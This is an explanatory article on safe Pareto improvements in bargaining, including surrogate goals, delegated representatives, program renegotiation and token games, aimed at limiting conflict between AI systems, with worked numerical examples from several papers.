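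### Making a fight less destructive

If demands will sometimes clash, the two sides can at least try to limit the damage. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how a conflict plays out so that no side ends up worse off than it would have been, however the bargaining would have gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives the rough idea in its 2026 research agenda: the two sides make conflict less harmful, but commit to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before.

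An agent could limit the harm from threats by adopting a *surrogate goal*, an additional goal whose failure does no real harm. In Tobias Baumann's example, the agent adopts the goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. It then responds to threats to make the sphere as it would to threats against what it really values. An extortionist who threatens to make the sphere is as likely to succeed as before, but if the agent refuses, carrying out the threat does no real harm.

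In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formally model games in which each player sends a representative to play for it. The players can jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do. In the paper's opening example, two countries want the same desert, where oil has been newly discovered, and they fear a war if both insist on annexing it.

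Suppose the resource in the 100-unit game is such a desert. If both sides demand 60 and have armies there, they fight a war that leaves each with 10. If they make the same demands without armies, they have a long legal dispute that leaves each with 35. Neither side would leave its army at home alone, because the other could then take everything. So they make a binding agreement to send unarmed representatives who will value a legal dispute at 10, as though it were a war.

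| Demands | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs the representatives use | Payoffs the two sides get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40 and 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 60 and 60 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 35, 35 |

The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Neither side's bargaining position changes, but whenever they would have gone to war, each now gets 35 instead of 10. The two sides can agree to this without deciding what division is fair or predicting who would have given way.

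The false valuation is essential. If the representatives valued the legal dispute at its true 35, each would demand 60 whenever it put the chance of the other doing so below two thirds, instead of below one quarter. Suppose both put that chance at 40 per cent. Under the threat of war, each would have demanded 40 and got 50. With the legal dispute valued at 35, both would demand 60 and get 35.

Each side could therefore gain by secretly telling its representative the true value, so each must be able to check the other's instructions. This may be feasible if the representatives are programs, but it is hardly feasible if they are people. Finding an improvement can also be hard. Under some assumptions about how the representatives play, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast for every large game.

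*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to outsiders who choose which game others will play. A market designer, for example, might be able to show that one set of rules is safely better than another without predicting how people would behave under either.

### Renegotiation between programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer's model is for players who can't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who do assign such probabilities and who submit programs that can read each other's code. Its method, *renegotiation*, adds a second stage to each player's default program.

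1. Each program works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
2. If the default demands are compatible, the programs carry them out.
3. If the demands clash, and both programs accept the same better outcome, they carry out that outcome instead.
4. If they don't accept the same one, they fight as they would have by default.

If a rival asks for more because renegotiation is available, a program can refuse to renegotiate with it. Otherwise, the rival would use renegotiation to make bolder demands at less risk.

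Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that sufficiently transparent agents plausibly have their own reasons to use programs of this kind. If all the agents use them, each gets at least as much as in its least preferred deal. If the possible deals in the 100-unit game are 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, that minimum is 40, four times what a fight would leave.

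### Commitments that others can check only afterwards

Many rivals can't read each other's code or inspect what their representatives have been told. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what each side did. A court could enforce such a commitment, or a side might keep it to protect its reputation.

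In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country claims either the disputed part or the whole seaway, by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one country claims the whole seaway, it provokes international outrage and gets a payoff of −10, while the other gets 10. By default, both countries therefore claim only the disputed part, and must choose whether to send their navies.

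The countries can agree to settle this with a *token game*. Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers together. They have agreed in advance what they will actually do for each pair of words, which may depend on a public random draw.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original game | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
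| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last case, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of joint control or war.) This rescaling doesn't change which choice is better, so the countries should choose as they would have by default. In both games, a country should choose its navy if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 3 in 13. But neither country is ever worse off on average than it would have been by default.

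Both countries claim the whole seaway, but only one sends its navy. That country gets 8 and the other gets −1. The draw picks the first country to send its navy two-thirds of the time, so it averages 5 and the second country averages 2.

A country that loses the draw may want to break the agreement, because claiming only the disputed part would give it 10 instead of −1. If detection is certain, the penalty must be greater than 11 for that country to deter it. Checking compliance afterward means the two sides don't need to know each other's intentions, but they still need a way to enforce the agreement.

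Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises not to take certain actions, which they call disarmament. Deciding whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete. If all sides can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can improve on any wasteful default outcome. This is a strong requirement, but a player might meet it by planning to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper, and then committing to a different action for each possible recommendation.

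Simple token games don't help in the 100-unit game. Neither the 60–40 deal nor the 40–60 deal can be improved for one side without hurting the other, so any rescaling must leave both unchanged. But a rescaling of this form that leaves 40 and 60 unchanged also leaves every other payoff unchanged, including the 10 from a fight.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get round this by bringing in an outside bettor. A and B agree that if both write down 60, they will divide the 100 units peacefully, keep 10 each, and pay the remaining 80 to the bettor. The bettor pays them a fixed price in advance. If the bettor thinks that each side will independently write 60 a quarter of the time, the chance that both do is 1/16, so the arrangement is worth 80/16, or 5. At that price, A and B each gain 2.5 whatever happens. They still lose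 as much as before when their demands clash, so their incentives don't change. The price must stay hidden until they have played, because it could reveal how likely the bettor thinks a clash is.

### Choosing an improvement, and the risk of more threats

The two sides must still bargain over which improvement to use. Avoiding a war in the 100-unit game saves 80 units. A would most like a replacement that gives it 90 and B 10, while B would like the reverse. If each accepts only its own favourite, they go to war and are no worse off than in the original game.

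Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper tests how serious this problem is, using 50,000 randomly generated games at each of seven sizes. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments let the players shift gains from one to the other.

Making conflict less destructive may also attract more threats. Suppose an extortionist can demand 20 from an agent that gives in 30 per cent of the time, and would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. The threat is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10, or −1, so a rational extortionist doesn't make it. Now suppose the agent adopts a surrogate goal, and the extortionist would lose only 5 by carrying out a threat against it. The threat is now worth 2.5 to the extortionist, and the agent loses an average of 6 instead of nothing. To remove the incentive in this example,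 the agent would have to give in less than 20 per cent of the time or choose a surrogate goal that the extortionist would still lose 10 by attacking.

Committing too early is another difficulty. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may lock in commitments that rule out any safe improvement or weaken other parties' reasons to agree to one. An agent that rushes to commit to a real war can't later accept a harmless substitute unless its original commitment left room for one.
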